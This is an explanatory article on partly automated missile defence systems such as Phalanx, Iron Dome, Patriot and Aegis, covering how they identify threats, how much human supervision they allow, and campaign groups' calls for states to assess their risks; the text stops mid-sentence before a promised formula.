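# Partly automated missile defence: misidentified threats, human supervision and the call for risk assessment

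## What is partly automated missile defence?

Partly automated missile defence uses machines to find, track and rank incoming missiles and rockets, and in some settings to shoot them down, while people set the limits and supervise. It is part of air defence, which uses sensors, computers and weapons to find and destroy aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones. Many systems use the same radar and launchers against both aircraft and missiles, so a crew waiting for a missile may also have to deal with an aeroplane that crosses its screen.

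How much the machine does depends on the system and the setting its crew has chosen. Some systems will not fire until a person gives the order. Others, once a commander has switched them to an automatic mode, attack whatever meets their preset criteria unless somebody stops them. Navies have had guns of this kind since about 1980. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, treated these defences as a step towards such weapons. The group granted that they seemed to pose less danger to civilians, since they stay in one place and shoot at munitions, but doubted that the people in charge could supervise them effectively.

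### One missile, step by step

Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying low over the sea towards a warship. Human control over the ship's response starts well before the missile appears. Officers decide whether the defences are on and in which mode. Crews generally keep the system updated with the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft to mark out zones where an attack is safe, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The crew also works under rules of engagement, which are orders on when a force may fire.

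A radar detects a missile by sending out radio signals and picking up the ones that bounce off it, without human involvement. A computer uses repeated returns to work out the object's position, speed and direction, and keeps these figures in a running record called a track. The crew sees the missile as this track on a display.

Threat evaluation comes next, to establish whether the track is hostile and how urgent the threat is. The computer on the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many warships carry, determines this by calculating whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is travelling. The gun engages only tracks within a set speed range, which the crew can adjust manually. Larger missile systems often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. People also play a larger part in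 the judgement on these systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study by two scholars of international relations, describes operators consulting their rules of engagement at this point, before they or the system treat the track as a target.

If several missiles arrive together, the computer ranks them by parameters that people set in advance. A close-in weapon system, a short-range gun or missile system that is the last defence of a ship or base, generally fires at the most imminent threat first. A system that protects a town may rank rockets by where they are likely to land.

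A warship or an air base seldom relies on a single system, so a person or a machine must also choose which weapon to use. Militaries link their radars, command posts and launchers into what they call integrated air defence. Bode and Watts describe a battle management stage, in which the defenders assess the threat, select a weapon and confirm the attack, followed by a stage in which that weapon's own equipment tracks the target and guides the shot. Longer-range missiles are used first. A gun such as the Phalanx fires at whatever gets past them, and by then there is no choice of weapon left to make.

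Practice varies most at the firing step. In one mode the operator has to order the system to fire, and in another the computer starts firing. The next step is to check whether the target is still flying, which the US Navy calls kill assessment. The Phalanx also does this by itself. It keeps shooting until it has destroyed or disabled the target, then turns to the next threat or ceases fire.

The whole sequence can be very short. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021), the data collection behind Watts and Bode's study, reproduces an account in which the Phalanx search radar picks up a threat at ten miles, the fire-control radar locks on at five, and the gun opens fire at about two. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers the ten miles in less than a minute and the last two in about eleven seconds.

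Little of this automation needs machine learning. SIPRI found that air defence systems generally identify incoming threats by trajectory and speed, and that this operating principle has not changed since the Second World War, although radars and computers have improved greatly. In 2021, Bode and Watts likewise described existing systems as working within a pre-programmed range of actions and listed machine learning as a possible future feature. However, Russian media had reported in 2020 that the Pantsir, a short-range system, had received an artificial intelligence upgrade that selects the best tactic against an attack, though no full technical account was public.

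### Who gives the order to fire

Air defence systems generally have two modes. In manual mode, the operator authorises the launch and manages the engagement, which is the attack on a single tracked object. The term "manual" is slightly misleading, because the machine still detects, tracks and ranks objects. In automatic mode, the system engages tracked objects that meet its preset criteria without a further order.

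The debate about robotic weapons uses a second set of terms. With a human in the loop, the system fires only when a person orders it to. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human out of the loop has no part in the attack. Manual mode therefore has a human in the loop, and automatic mode has a human on the loop. SIPRI reported that all air defence systems are meant to operate under human supervision, with a commander who decides to activate the weapon and can halt it.

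Bode and Watts wanted a finer scale, and adapted one from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It runs from most human control to least:

- A person deliberates about a specific target and then starts the attack.
- A person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests.
- The program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
- The program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
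- The program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sources apply the labels to this scale inconsistently. Bode and Watts put required approval under "on the loop" in one part of their study and "in the loop" in another. SIPRI and Human Rights Watch would call it "in the loop". The SIPRI usage is clearer because it depends on what happens when the person does nothing. A system that needs approval will not fire, whereas one that the person can only veto can.

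Bode and Watts argue that this difference between approving an attack and vetoing one can disappear in practice. By the time a request for approval reaches the operator, the machine has already identified the track, ranked it and worked out the interception. The operator has seconds to respond and may have no information except what the same machine displays. If the operator refuses and the missile is real, it will get through. Under those conditions, an operator cannot build a case for an attack from scratch, and can at most look for a reason to refuse and approve the attack if there isn't one.

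In March 2018 Israel's Iron Dome system launched interceptors at what turned out to be heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza. The commander of Israel's air defence forces, Zvika Haimovich, denied any human or technical error and attributed the launch to an over-sensitive system. Watts and Bode also quote him as saying "we had five seconds to decide". Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare whom Human Rights Watch cites, said that operators of the American C-RAM gun had half a second to override it and that few were willing to challenge the machine.

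The argument is strongest for last-ditch weapons like these, because a long-range system that detects an aircraft several minutes away gives its crew some time to ask questions. The formal rule still matters when time is short, because it affects what happens if the operator freezes. In manual mode a missile may get through, and in automatic mode the system may fire on an airliner.

### Five systems

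The American company Raytheon makes the Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars. In automatic mode, it carries out every step from searching for targets to assessing whether they were destroyed, but the crew can override it manually. Operators do more against slower targets. In early versions of the Block 1B upgrade, for example, an operator had to point the gun at small boats with the help of optical sensors.

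Official accounts of the operator's role differ. The US Navy describes the Phalanx as a weapon that engages automatically. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering a parliamentary question to the British defence ministry, said that a human must authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx. Yet, as Watts pointed out in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament, the same ministry called it an "automated" weapon in a doctrine paper that it has since withdrawn. Perhaps British crews kept the gun in manual mode and authorised each engagement themselves, or perhaps the ministry counted switching on the automatic mode as authorisation.

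The United States first sent the land version, called C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar), to bases in Iraq in 2005. It engages only projectiles in the air, whereas the ship's gun can also fire at surface craft. SIPRI attributed this restriction mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. A US Army publication stated that a human operator certifies each target. Singer described the operator as having only a veto, which is hard to reconcile with the Army's account unless certifying a target means little more than not objecting to it.

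Germany ordered **Mantis** to protect its bases in Afghanistan from rockets and mortars. The system has up to six 35-millimetre guns, two sensor units and a command post, and its shells release clouds of tungsten pellets. Operators study the air situation and decide whether to activate the system, which then detects and engages targets by itself. In 2012 Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator, who according to press reports "only has to monitor", could also override the guns. By 2021 Watts and Bode could report, from a study published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Germany, that operators can shut the system down rapidly if it has picked a wrong target or the situation changes.

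Israel has used Iron Dome since 2011 against rockets and artillery shells. A radar tracks the rocket, and software predicts where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the system does not launch an interceptor. This sorting is the most consequential task the system performs without a human, because it determines which rockets the operator has to consider.

Accounts of what happens next vary widely. According to Human Rights Watch, the system sends a recommendation to an operator, who must decide at once whether to fire. The US defence department said in 2020 that there is always a person in the loop. Other analysts have called Iron Dome "fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets", and Israeli officials said early in its development that they wanted a design capable of both. These accounts are consistent if the system has an automatic mode that its crews seldom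 use, but that is a guess about Israeli practice.

Patriot, an American missile system that the US Army declared fully operational in 1985, defends a wide area against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. It can reportedly track up to 100 targets and supply guidance data for up to nine missiles. Three people work in its engagement control station, the only part of the system with a crew. Software upgrades in the late 1980s enabled it to intercept ballistic missiles and made it more automated. John Hawley, who helped develop Patriot and later studied its crews, wrote that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for "direct, in-the-loop human participation".

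Hawley describes "near-autonomous operations" in automatic mode. The missile defence project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a nearly autonomous system in which only the final launch decision needs a person. Both can be right, since they may be describing different modes. Raytheon's 2005 publicity confused two kinds of supervision by advertising "man-in-the-loop (human) override". A person in the loop gives the order to begin with, so an override implies a person on the loop.

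**Aegis** links most of the fighting equipment on American and allied warships, including radars, computers and weapons. It can handle threats from the air, the surface and under water at the same time, and its radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets. The US Navy describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill", but crews do not normally let it carry out that whole sequence unprompted. SIPRI reported that they reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. For other targets, a person decides whether to fire, using the information the computers display.

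### Why automation came, and how far it has spread

For much of the twentieth century, air defence depended on people with fast reflexes. The US Navy's Second World War Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance an aircraft would travel while the shells were in the air, but a gunner still had to keep the plane in the crosshairs. During the same war, Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the Mark 56, which SIPRI regards as the first automatic air defence system. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles then reduced the time human crews had to respond.

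In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water. The attack shocked navies, because designers had until then thought mainly about attacks by fighter aircraft. Many automatic close-in weapons followed, including the French Crotale in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the Phalanx in 1980. On land, insurgents' rockets and mortars in Iraq and Afghanistan later created the same problem of small, fast objects arriving with very little warning.

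Bode and Watts see something of a self-fulfilling prophecy in this history, in which militaries' stated need for faster reactions keeps producing reasons to automate. That may be partly true of later upgrades, but it explains the beginning poorly, because the attacker chose the speed that the crew of the Eilat faced.

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defence systems in 2017, and 63 of them had more than one type. Far fewer countries make them. The United States had produced the most varieties, with eleven, followed by Russia with eight. By 2017, manufacturers had built more than 850 Phalanx guns for about two dozen countries. The count of 89, which Bode and Watts still used in 2021, includes systems that cannot fire without an order, and it does not show how many countries let their systems fire without one.

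More such weapons are on the way, at least in Europe and North America. NATO's latest capability targets include quadrupling its air and missile defence, according to *Progress and Shortfalls in Europe's Defence* (2025), a survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. The institute expects the targets to be hard to reach.

The catalogue by Watts and Bode describes individual systems in unusual detail. It covers 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated: eleven close-in weapons, eleven area defence systems and six ballistic missile defences. Each entry gives the system's history, users, range, targets and upgrades, and collects published statements about its automation. Watts and Bode added two rough indicators of how much room a system leaves for human control: the time from detection to engagement and the number of targets it can handle at once. They wanted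 to see whether successive upgrades had eroded that control, and concluded that in some situations they had. The study was published in collaboration with Drone Wars UK, a non-governmental organisation, and argues for a treaty, which is more relevant to its judgements of the systems than to its descriptions of them.

The researchers acknowledged that they worked from manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press, and never watched a system in operation. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate automation to customers and to play it down before the United Nations, and neither they nor defence ministries are likely to publicise failed tests. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because in some documents it means only that a battery can work without a link to the rest of the air defence network. Many entries have gaps. The Phalanx entry gives no reaction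 time, and the Chinese HQ-9 entry has almost nothing on automation.

The most serious gap concerns rules of engagement, which determine whether a crew may use an automatic mode, against which targets, and for how long. These rules are largely hidden from the public and change with the conflict. An entry that records an automatic mode is good evidence that a crew could let the system fire by itself, but very weak evidence of how often any crew has done so.

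## What do campaign groups say states should assess?

In April 2015, three campaigners asked the countries that own automatic missile defences to account for them. Diplomats were in Geneva that week to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular arms. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, counted 90 countries at the meeting. The three campaigners came from groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Mary Wareham coordinated. It wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without human intervention.

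Sputnik's news story *Partially Autonomous Missile Defense Systems Need Threats Assessment* reported the campaign groups' request and named Iron Dome, the Phalanx and C-RAM. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, said that states should assess existing highly autonomous systems and "articulate why they do not pose the same dangers that killer robots might". Thomas Nash directed Article 36, a British group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. He said that systems which detect incoming missiles are "a bit different" from weapons that could choose among many possible targets, but he wanted their owners to "explain how they ensure meaningful human control over every individual attack". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), worried that militaries could extend the use of such weapons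 to human targets.

Goose asked for a comparison with a weapon that did not yet exist. His wording partly presupposes the answer, since it invites states to say why their systems are less dangerous rather than whether they are. Nash wanted a description of procedure. Sharkey worried about what a military might do next, which no study of a current gun can settle.

Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its story named no Russian system, although Russia makes several. The groups' own papers are better evidence, and they firmly support Nash. Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), which collects the group's speeches from that week, includes a call for states to discuss how they ensure control over existing weapons. On the last day of the meeting, Matthew Bolton made much the same request on behalf of Sharkey's committee, ICRAC, asking for "a more transparent discussion"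 that would cover "automated defense systems" (ICRAC, 2015).

There is less on record from Goose. At the start of the week, Human Rights Watch (2015) asked for more transparency about growing autonomy in weapons generally. Goose's closing speech, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event* (2015), did not mention existing defences. Still, the remark to Sputnik is consistent with Human Rights Watch's position since 2012, when it urged states to start reviewing technologies that could lead to fully autonomous weapons and counted automatic defences among the precursors.

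### What an answer would have to contain

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Article 36 (2016) later listed its key elements, including timely human judgement, the potential to intervene in time, and accountability. None of these is precise enough to test a missile battery against, and the group admitted that they could not immediately be used to determine how much control is enough.

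The campaign groups' most practical questions are in a briefing for diplomats. Article 36 (2014) rejected the idea that having a person in or on the loop is enough for control. Someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, does not have meaningful control. A commander needs information about the target, what surrounds it and what the weapon will do to it.

The briefing's main example is a sensor-fused weapon. A soldier fires it over a chosen area, where it searches for something like the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus also has a warm engine. The group calls heat a proxy indicator, a feature a machine can measure that stands in for the intended target. Missile defences work the same way, using speed and heading as proxies. According to Article 36, neither the makers of sensor-fused weapons nor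 the states that field them had published which civilian objects might fit the profile, or how they had tested for this.

The group named "naval or land based missile defence systems" among the weapons whose limits states should explain. Applied to them, its questions come to roughly this:

- How does the system recognise a valid target, and what else could fit the same description?
- What research has the state done on such false matches?
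- What technical, legal and policy limits restrict the time and area in which the system acts by itself?
- In what kind of surroundings do commanders let it do so?
- How do they decide that those limits are good enough?

Oddly, the list does not include a count of past false alarms and mistaken engagements, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the control works.

Nash's phrase "every individual attack" matters because the laws of war apply attack by attack, so a commander has to judge the risk to civilians for each one. In its speeches that April, Article 36 warned that automation could stretch the meaning of an attack until this judgement became meaningless. It said the user has less control if the weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, relies on broader proxies, or works among more objects that resemble the target. Suppose a warship leaves its gun in automatic mode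 all night near a busy air route. Nobody makes a fresh decision about each burst of fire, so the commander has judged every attack only if the whole night counts as one attack. A single decision at dusk would then cover everything that flies past until morning. Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several uses of force, but insisted that an attack must have limits in time and space.

The group wanted these explanations partly to help diplomats draw a line for future weapons. Before the April meeting, Article 36 had also called them essential for "evaluating current conduct", a more uncomfortable purpose for a defence ministry. At the meeting, it said that nobody should develop or use a weapon if nobody can demonstrate meaningful control over it. A state that answered candidly might therefore have shown that its own gun failed this standard. The groups did not ask for that result,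 but the possibility gave states a reason to stay vague.

Some governments preferred to rely on the legal reviews of new weapons that the treaty already requires. The campaigners thought this far too little. In its *Statement to CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), Article 36 predicted that national reviews would produce widely different standards, and it asked states to bring concrete examples to the 2015 meeting of how they manage weapons that detect and engage targets. In Geneva it complained that few states carry out the reviews and that those that do reveal little about them. Reviewers also examine a weapon's normal, intended use and not particular attacks. Article 36 therefore asked what in the review of a weapon intended purely for defence would oblige the forces that receive it to use it only that way.

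### Why the groups did not seek a ban on missile defence

None of the three groups asked states to give up these systems. Human Rights Watch wanted other weapons outlawed in its 2012 report, but wrote that automatic defences "warrant further study". It raised concerns about falling shrapnel and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, but thought these stationary defences seemed less dangerous to civilians.

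A few months later Human Rights Watch made the exemption explicit. In November 2012 the US defence department had issued a directive that allowed weapons to select and engage targets under human supervision for local defence, against attacks that were very fast or came in overwhelming numbers. It did not allow them to select humans as targets. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* criticised much of the directive but noted that the lighter rules for these weapons matched the organisation's own view, which did not envisage the ban covering automatic defences.

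It exempted them because they are automatic and not autonomous. It took the distinction from Sharkey, who says an automatic robot carries out a fixed sequence in a structured environment, like an arm that paints cars in a factory, while an autonomous one copes with open, unstructured surroundings. This seems a weak basis for the exemption. Empty ocean in wartime may be nearly as orderly as a factory, but the sky over a battlefield is much less so because it contains friendly jets and perhaps airliners.

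In 2012, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was on the loop but supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of it. C-RAM seems to meet that definition given Singer's half-second veto, which the same report quoted, but the organisation denied that C-RAM was fully autonomous. Chris Jenks, who teaches at Southern Methodist University, raised a similar objection in Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*. He argued that a definition covering any system able to "select and engage targets without human intervention" already includes Patriot, but Wareham disagreed.

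Jenks is more convincing on the wording. The stronger argument for an exemption was always based on the target, because a gun that can only shoot down rockets cannot be used to massacre a crowd.

Sharkey's worry also matters because an exemption that depends on the target no longer applies if the target changes. There was some evidence that the target could change. Human Rights Watch reported that South Korea had installed sentry guns for testing along its border with the North in 2010. Their heat and motion sensors could detect a person two miles away by day. A human had to order them to fire, but an engineering journal reported that they also had an automatic mode. However, the sentry gun was a separate design, not a converted missile defence. The Phalanx is a closer case because its later versions also engage small boats, which have crews. ICRAC (2015) raised the broader fear at the Geneva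 meeting when it asked states to consider armed autonomous systems in policing and border control, including ones meant to injure rather than kill.

### Has a smaller human role become normal?

In 2021, Bode and Watts made a more ambitious argument for examining existing defences. In the 2015 request, these systems served mainly as a baseline for measuring future weapons. Bode and Watts think the standard of human control in these systems has already declined.

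Bode and Watts argue that militaries automated one task after another until the operator was watching the weapon rather than controlling it. The remaining job was small but "impossibly complex", because the operator has seconds to assess a decision that the machine has reached by a process the operator may not understand. Specialists in how people work with machines recognised the problem, and militaries changed some operating practices but did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation. Over the decades, they say, the people concerned came to see the reduced role as appropriate. Bode and Watts call this a norm, meaning an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour, even if only one group holds it and nobody writes it down. It worries them because diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree a standard of human control while existing practice sets a lower one.

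They also said what real control over a particular attack would need. In the summary that Drone Wars UK put on its website, Bode and Watts set out three conditions:

- The operator understands how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator understands the situation well enough.
- The operator is able to question the machine's choice and does not simply trust it.

The full study adds that operators should be able to abort an attack. It treats the conditions as hard limits that belong in international law. It says strict training is necessary but will not by itself give operators control when the system's speed or complexity prevents it.

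The conditions are useful whether or not the claim about a norm is right, and there is less evidence for that claim. What crews do becomes a norm when the people involved think it proper and would object if somebody did otherwise. Half of Bode and Watts's evidence is a catalogue that records what machines can do and contains little about what anyone thinks is proper. The other half is five disasters or friendly-fire incidents. Bode and Watts chose these because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how crews normally work.

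Another difficulty is that Bode and Watts describe the norm as implicitly understood and not stated by policymakers. Their silence could mean acceptance, but it could equally mean secrecy or a belief that a slower defence would get the crew killed. States' public statements often point away from acceptance. Wareham recorded that 18 of the 32 countries in the opening debate of April 2015 expressed interest in meaningful human control.

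There is better evidence for a norm in documents that state it openly. Under the American directive of 2012, supervision is enough when a weapon is defending a place against a very fast or massed attack. Britain told the 2015 meeting that a person always sets the parameters of a defensive system's automatic mode, apparently treating this as the human involvement that counted. Human Rights Watch also accepted lighter rules for such systems. So there probably is a norm, at least in some Western countries, that permits a reduced human role in defence against munitions, but it is narrower and less hidden than the one Bode and Watts describe. A study of air defence alone cannot show whether this norm has lowered expectations for weapons that seek out tanks or people.

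Bode and Watts's first recommendation is that states make current operating practices public. This objection doesn't undermine it, because disclosure makes sense even if all that exists is a practice.

### Are munitions a special case?

An obvious objection to Bode and Watts is that shooting down a rocket is unlike any other use of force, because the rocket has no rights and may arrive before the operator has finished thinking. On this view, a small human role in missile defence is a sensible response to the lack of time, and is no guide to the role people should have elsewhere.

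In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the campaign group Article 36 (2024) tried to reassure governments that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not outlaw their missile defences. It argued that meaningful human control of these systems is possible because users can understand what will trigger them and can control where and for how long they operate. It also argued that the systems target weapons, not people.

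This argument is hard to fault when Iron Dome intercepts a rocket. But Article 36 also listed Aegis, which can engage crewed aircraft. A treaty lawyer can say that Aegis does not target people directly, but shooting down an aircraft can still kill the people on board. The special case is therefore strongest for systems that can engage only munitions, and weakens as the range of possible targets widens.

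The other reason concerns when people must exercise control. Article 36 would require users to understand the system, evaluate the setting where they plan to use it, and limit how long and over what area it operates. Bode and Watts ask for much the same understanding, but they also want the operator to be able to question the machine's choice of a particular target. If a destroyer switches its Phalanx to automatic for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea, its captain may have met all of Article 36's duties, but the crew still has no time to question anything when a missile is two miles away. Applied strictly, Bode and Watts's third condition would rule out automatic mode for almost any last-ditch gun, which goes well beyond what the campaigners asked for in 2015.

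Recent legal work gives the stricter view some support. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and singling out the actual object. Because the duty concerns the particular thing the weapon will strike, a commander cannot fully meet it by switching the system on. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise holds in a position paper (ICRC, 2026) that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where.

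The part of the check that the commander leaves to the machine is trivial if only rockets can match the criteria, but it is the most important part if an airliner could match them too.

### The groups' position in 2025 and 2026

The campaigners have changed their demand since 2015, including how it applies to existing defences. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, no longer calls only for a ban. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) backed a "two-tier" treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and place duties on the users of others. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) urged all states to attend UN consultations in New York that May, and cited the Secretary-General's call for such a treaty by 2026.

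The coalition wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control and weapons that target humans. Stop Killer Robots (2025) singled out the same two kinds at the UN General Assembly that October. Missile defences would normally be regulated rather than banned. Article 36's *Autonomous Weapons*, the group's current summary of its position, describes this regulation as ensuring meaningful human control over everything the treaty does not ban.

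Human Rights Watch has shifted in the same direction. In 2013 it preferred to call missile defences automatic and leave them outside its proposed ban. Its current introduction to the subject, *Killer Robots*, acknowledges that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, within limits on their type, duration, area and surroundings. The newer approach would bring missile defences under a treaty, with duties attached. A state that owns a Phalanx would have more obligations than under the 2013 proposal, but the weapon would still not be banned.

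On one point the groups have become less demanding. When Article 36 proposed in 2024 that states use missile defences in accordance with a treaty's duties, it added that this was "in line with current practice". Ten years earlier it had asked states to show that this was so, and it cited no state's answer to support the claim. It may have made this concession to keep worried governments in the talks. The claim may be correct, but Bode and Watts had already devoted a study to arguing the opposite.

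Attention has moved to artificial intelligence that helps people choose targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, called for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions and immediate transparency about its role in the use of force. The organisation feared that the standard of civilian protection would gradually fall as militaries got used to limited human judgement. Bode and Watts had made a similar argument about air defence. The briefing mentions air and missile defence only in a list of uses, and leaves autonomous weapons to the proposed treaty. Read literally, the moratorium would cover a missile defence system that used AI to recommend targets to a human operator, but not one that selected its targets and fired by itself.

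## How does a system decide that something is a threat?

Article 36 asked states how their missile defences recognise a target and what else might fit the same description. Armed forces usually keep the exact rules secret, but engineers have published the general methods, and accident investigators have described several ways the evidence can be wrong.

The review *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) splits the judgement of whether something is a threat into capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to assess from an aircraft's type, weapons and distance, but intent is much harder because no sensor detects it. People and computers have to infer it from how the aircraft moves, what it transmits and whether it answers, and an innocent aircraft can do most of the same things as an attacker.

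### What the evidence can show

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarised studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in the control rooms of Aegis ships. They typically used six to thirteen of eighteen possible clues to assess each aircraft. The most important were, in order, the aircraft's origin, its IFF response, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from an airliner route and radar emissions. Speed and heading ranked lower, although a last-ditch gun such as the Phalanx relies on them almost entirely.

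A faster aircraft generally looks more threatening. In the model that Liebhaber and Feher describe, an aircraft near the coast gains 0.2 points of threat at 250 knots and 1.8 points at 500 knots, on a scale from one to seven. High speed rules out a helicopter, but an airliner at cruising height flies about as fast as many cruise missiles. The measured speed may also be wrong. Roux and van Vuuren (2008) report in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* that a long-range search radar may update only every ten seconds, with range errors of 100 metres or more. If two successive readings are each 100 metres out in opposite directions, the computed speed is wrong by 20 metres a second, or about 40 knots. Averaging more readings reduces the error but delays the detection of a real change.

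A conventional search radar for a ground-based battery measures distance and direction but not height. Radars that measure height use the target's angle above the horizon, and at 50 kilometres an error of one degree shifts the estimate by nearly 900 metres. Even an accurate height is ambiguous, because a missile may fly low to hide from radar and an airliner flies low when it lands. A steady climb is better evidence that the target is an airliner leaving an airport, but the crew needs several good readings to identify one.

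Heading shows whether an object is coming closer and how near it will pass, but not whether it is attacking or following a scheduled route that crosses the defended site. The measured heading also depends on the radar's alignment. According to the Iranian investigation, as reported by Janes (2020), an Iranian crew moved their missile launcher near Tehran in January 2020 and failed to realign it with north. They then believed that a Ukrainian airliner was approaching from a different direction. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian government study, cites missile experts who said that this error should not have affected the airliner's apparent speed or climb, so the crew still had those clues.

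"Radar signature" can mean two things. One is the pattern in the reflected signal, which may reveal an aircraft's shape or the rotation of its jet engines. Roux and van Vuuren note that techniques that analyse this pattern generally work at short range and require the radar to dwell on the target for a long time. The other is the target's own radar transmissions, which the crews in Liebhaber and Feher's study used to identify the type of aircraft. An aircraft with its radar off gives no such clue, and many types carry the same equipment. Reflections from the ground, unusual atmospheric conditions and electronic noise can corrupt the radar picture even without enemy interference.

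### Why silence does not prove hostility

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the most direct way to identify an aircraft, but it can only identify friendly ones. A correct reply to an encrypted military query is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, an airliner without the military equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or the wrong code.

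Such failures have happened repeatedly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, found that the encrypted system then in use, Mode 4, had "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war. Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The equipment that sends the query can also be at fault. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes repeated IFF faults in an American carrier group in the weeks before its cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reported that returning jets appeared as unknown contacts to operators who did not know about the malfunction.

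Mode 4's successor, Mode 5, has a new encrypted signal and more modern signal processing, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office. Fewer friendly platforms should fail to reply, which makes a missing reply stronger evidence of a threat. It still isn't proof, because Mode 5 identifies only friendly platforms that carry a transponder and are in line of sight. DOT&E therefore expected commanders to combine Mode 5 with other methods.

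### Flight plans and second opinions

Civil air traffic data can explain a track that would otherwise look threatening. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, air traffic computers match a track with a flight plan. The radar processing system provides the position, speed and, if the aircraft has the right transponder, height and a code. The flight plan adds the aircraft's identity and where it is meant to go. A track that follows a published corridor and matches a plan is probably an airliner, though an attacker could use the same corridor.

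A mismatch proves much less, because a pilot may leave a corridor to avoid a storm. A guideline from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (2024), lists more mundane causes, including crews who type ABC123 instead of ABC321 and staff who do not update the data for a delayed or cancelled flight. An air defence crew with an outdated timetable could therefore see an airliner they did not expect.

Reports from other sensors can settle some of these doubts, but first a computer has to work out which reports describe the same object. It compares positions, speeds and times, and joins reports that agree within a set tolerance. If a second radar's report arrives four seconds late without a correct time stamp, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second will have moved a kilometre in the meantime, and the computer may create two tracks for it. A looser tolerance prevents some duplicates but can cause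 the computer to merge two neighbouring aircraft into one track.

Duplicate tracks clutter the display, and one may be labelled friendly while the other is labelled unknown. For this reason, officers who advised on Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display wanted a history of each aircraft's track numbers. A changed track number was part of the confusion on the American cruiser Vincennes in 1988. The Defense Science Board found that the links between major American systems, and their ability to match tracks, were far less developed than people tended to assume, and that a battery could be "very much alone".

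### From a label to a ranking

The simplest way to combine the evidence is with written rules. Roux and van Vuuren (2008) give examples for a conventional war. A system may label an aircraft hostile or unknown if it responds incorrectly to an IFF query, has no insignia, emits smoke or drops paratroopers. It can alert the operator when an aircraft leaves a safety lane or flies at a forbidden height. It can also flag an aircraft if its speed differs from its recent average by more than a chosen amount.

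Anyone with access to such rules can read them and look for exceptions. For example, a damaged friendly jet returning to base may trail smoke and have no working transponder, which would meet two of the criteria. Rules based on flight paths can also misclassify friendly aircraft. In 2003, such rules led a Patriot battery to classify a British Tornado jet as a missile.

Once tracks have labels, the computer can rank them by urgency. A common measure is the closest point of approach, which is the nearest an object will come if nothing changes course. For example, suppose an aircraft is 40 kilometres east and 10 kilometres north of a stationary ship, flying due west at 250 metres a second. It will reach its closest point in 160 seconds, 10 kilometres north of the ship.

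A cruder measure divides distance by speed. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) uses it to estimate time to impact in a simulation, assuming that every object is flying straight at its target. For the same aircraft, it gives an impact in about 165 seconds, although the aircraft would miss by 10 kilometres. This estimate is reasonable for incoming missiles but misleading for anything that might just be passing.

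Roux and van Vuuren also published a formula for ranking aircraft when there are several places to defend:

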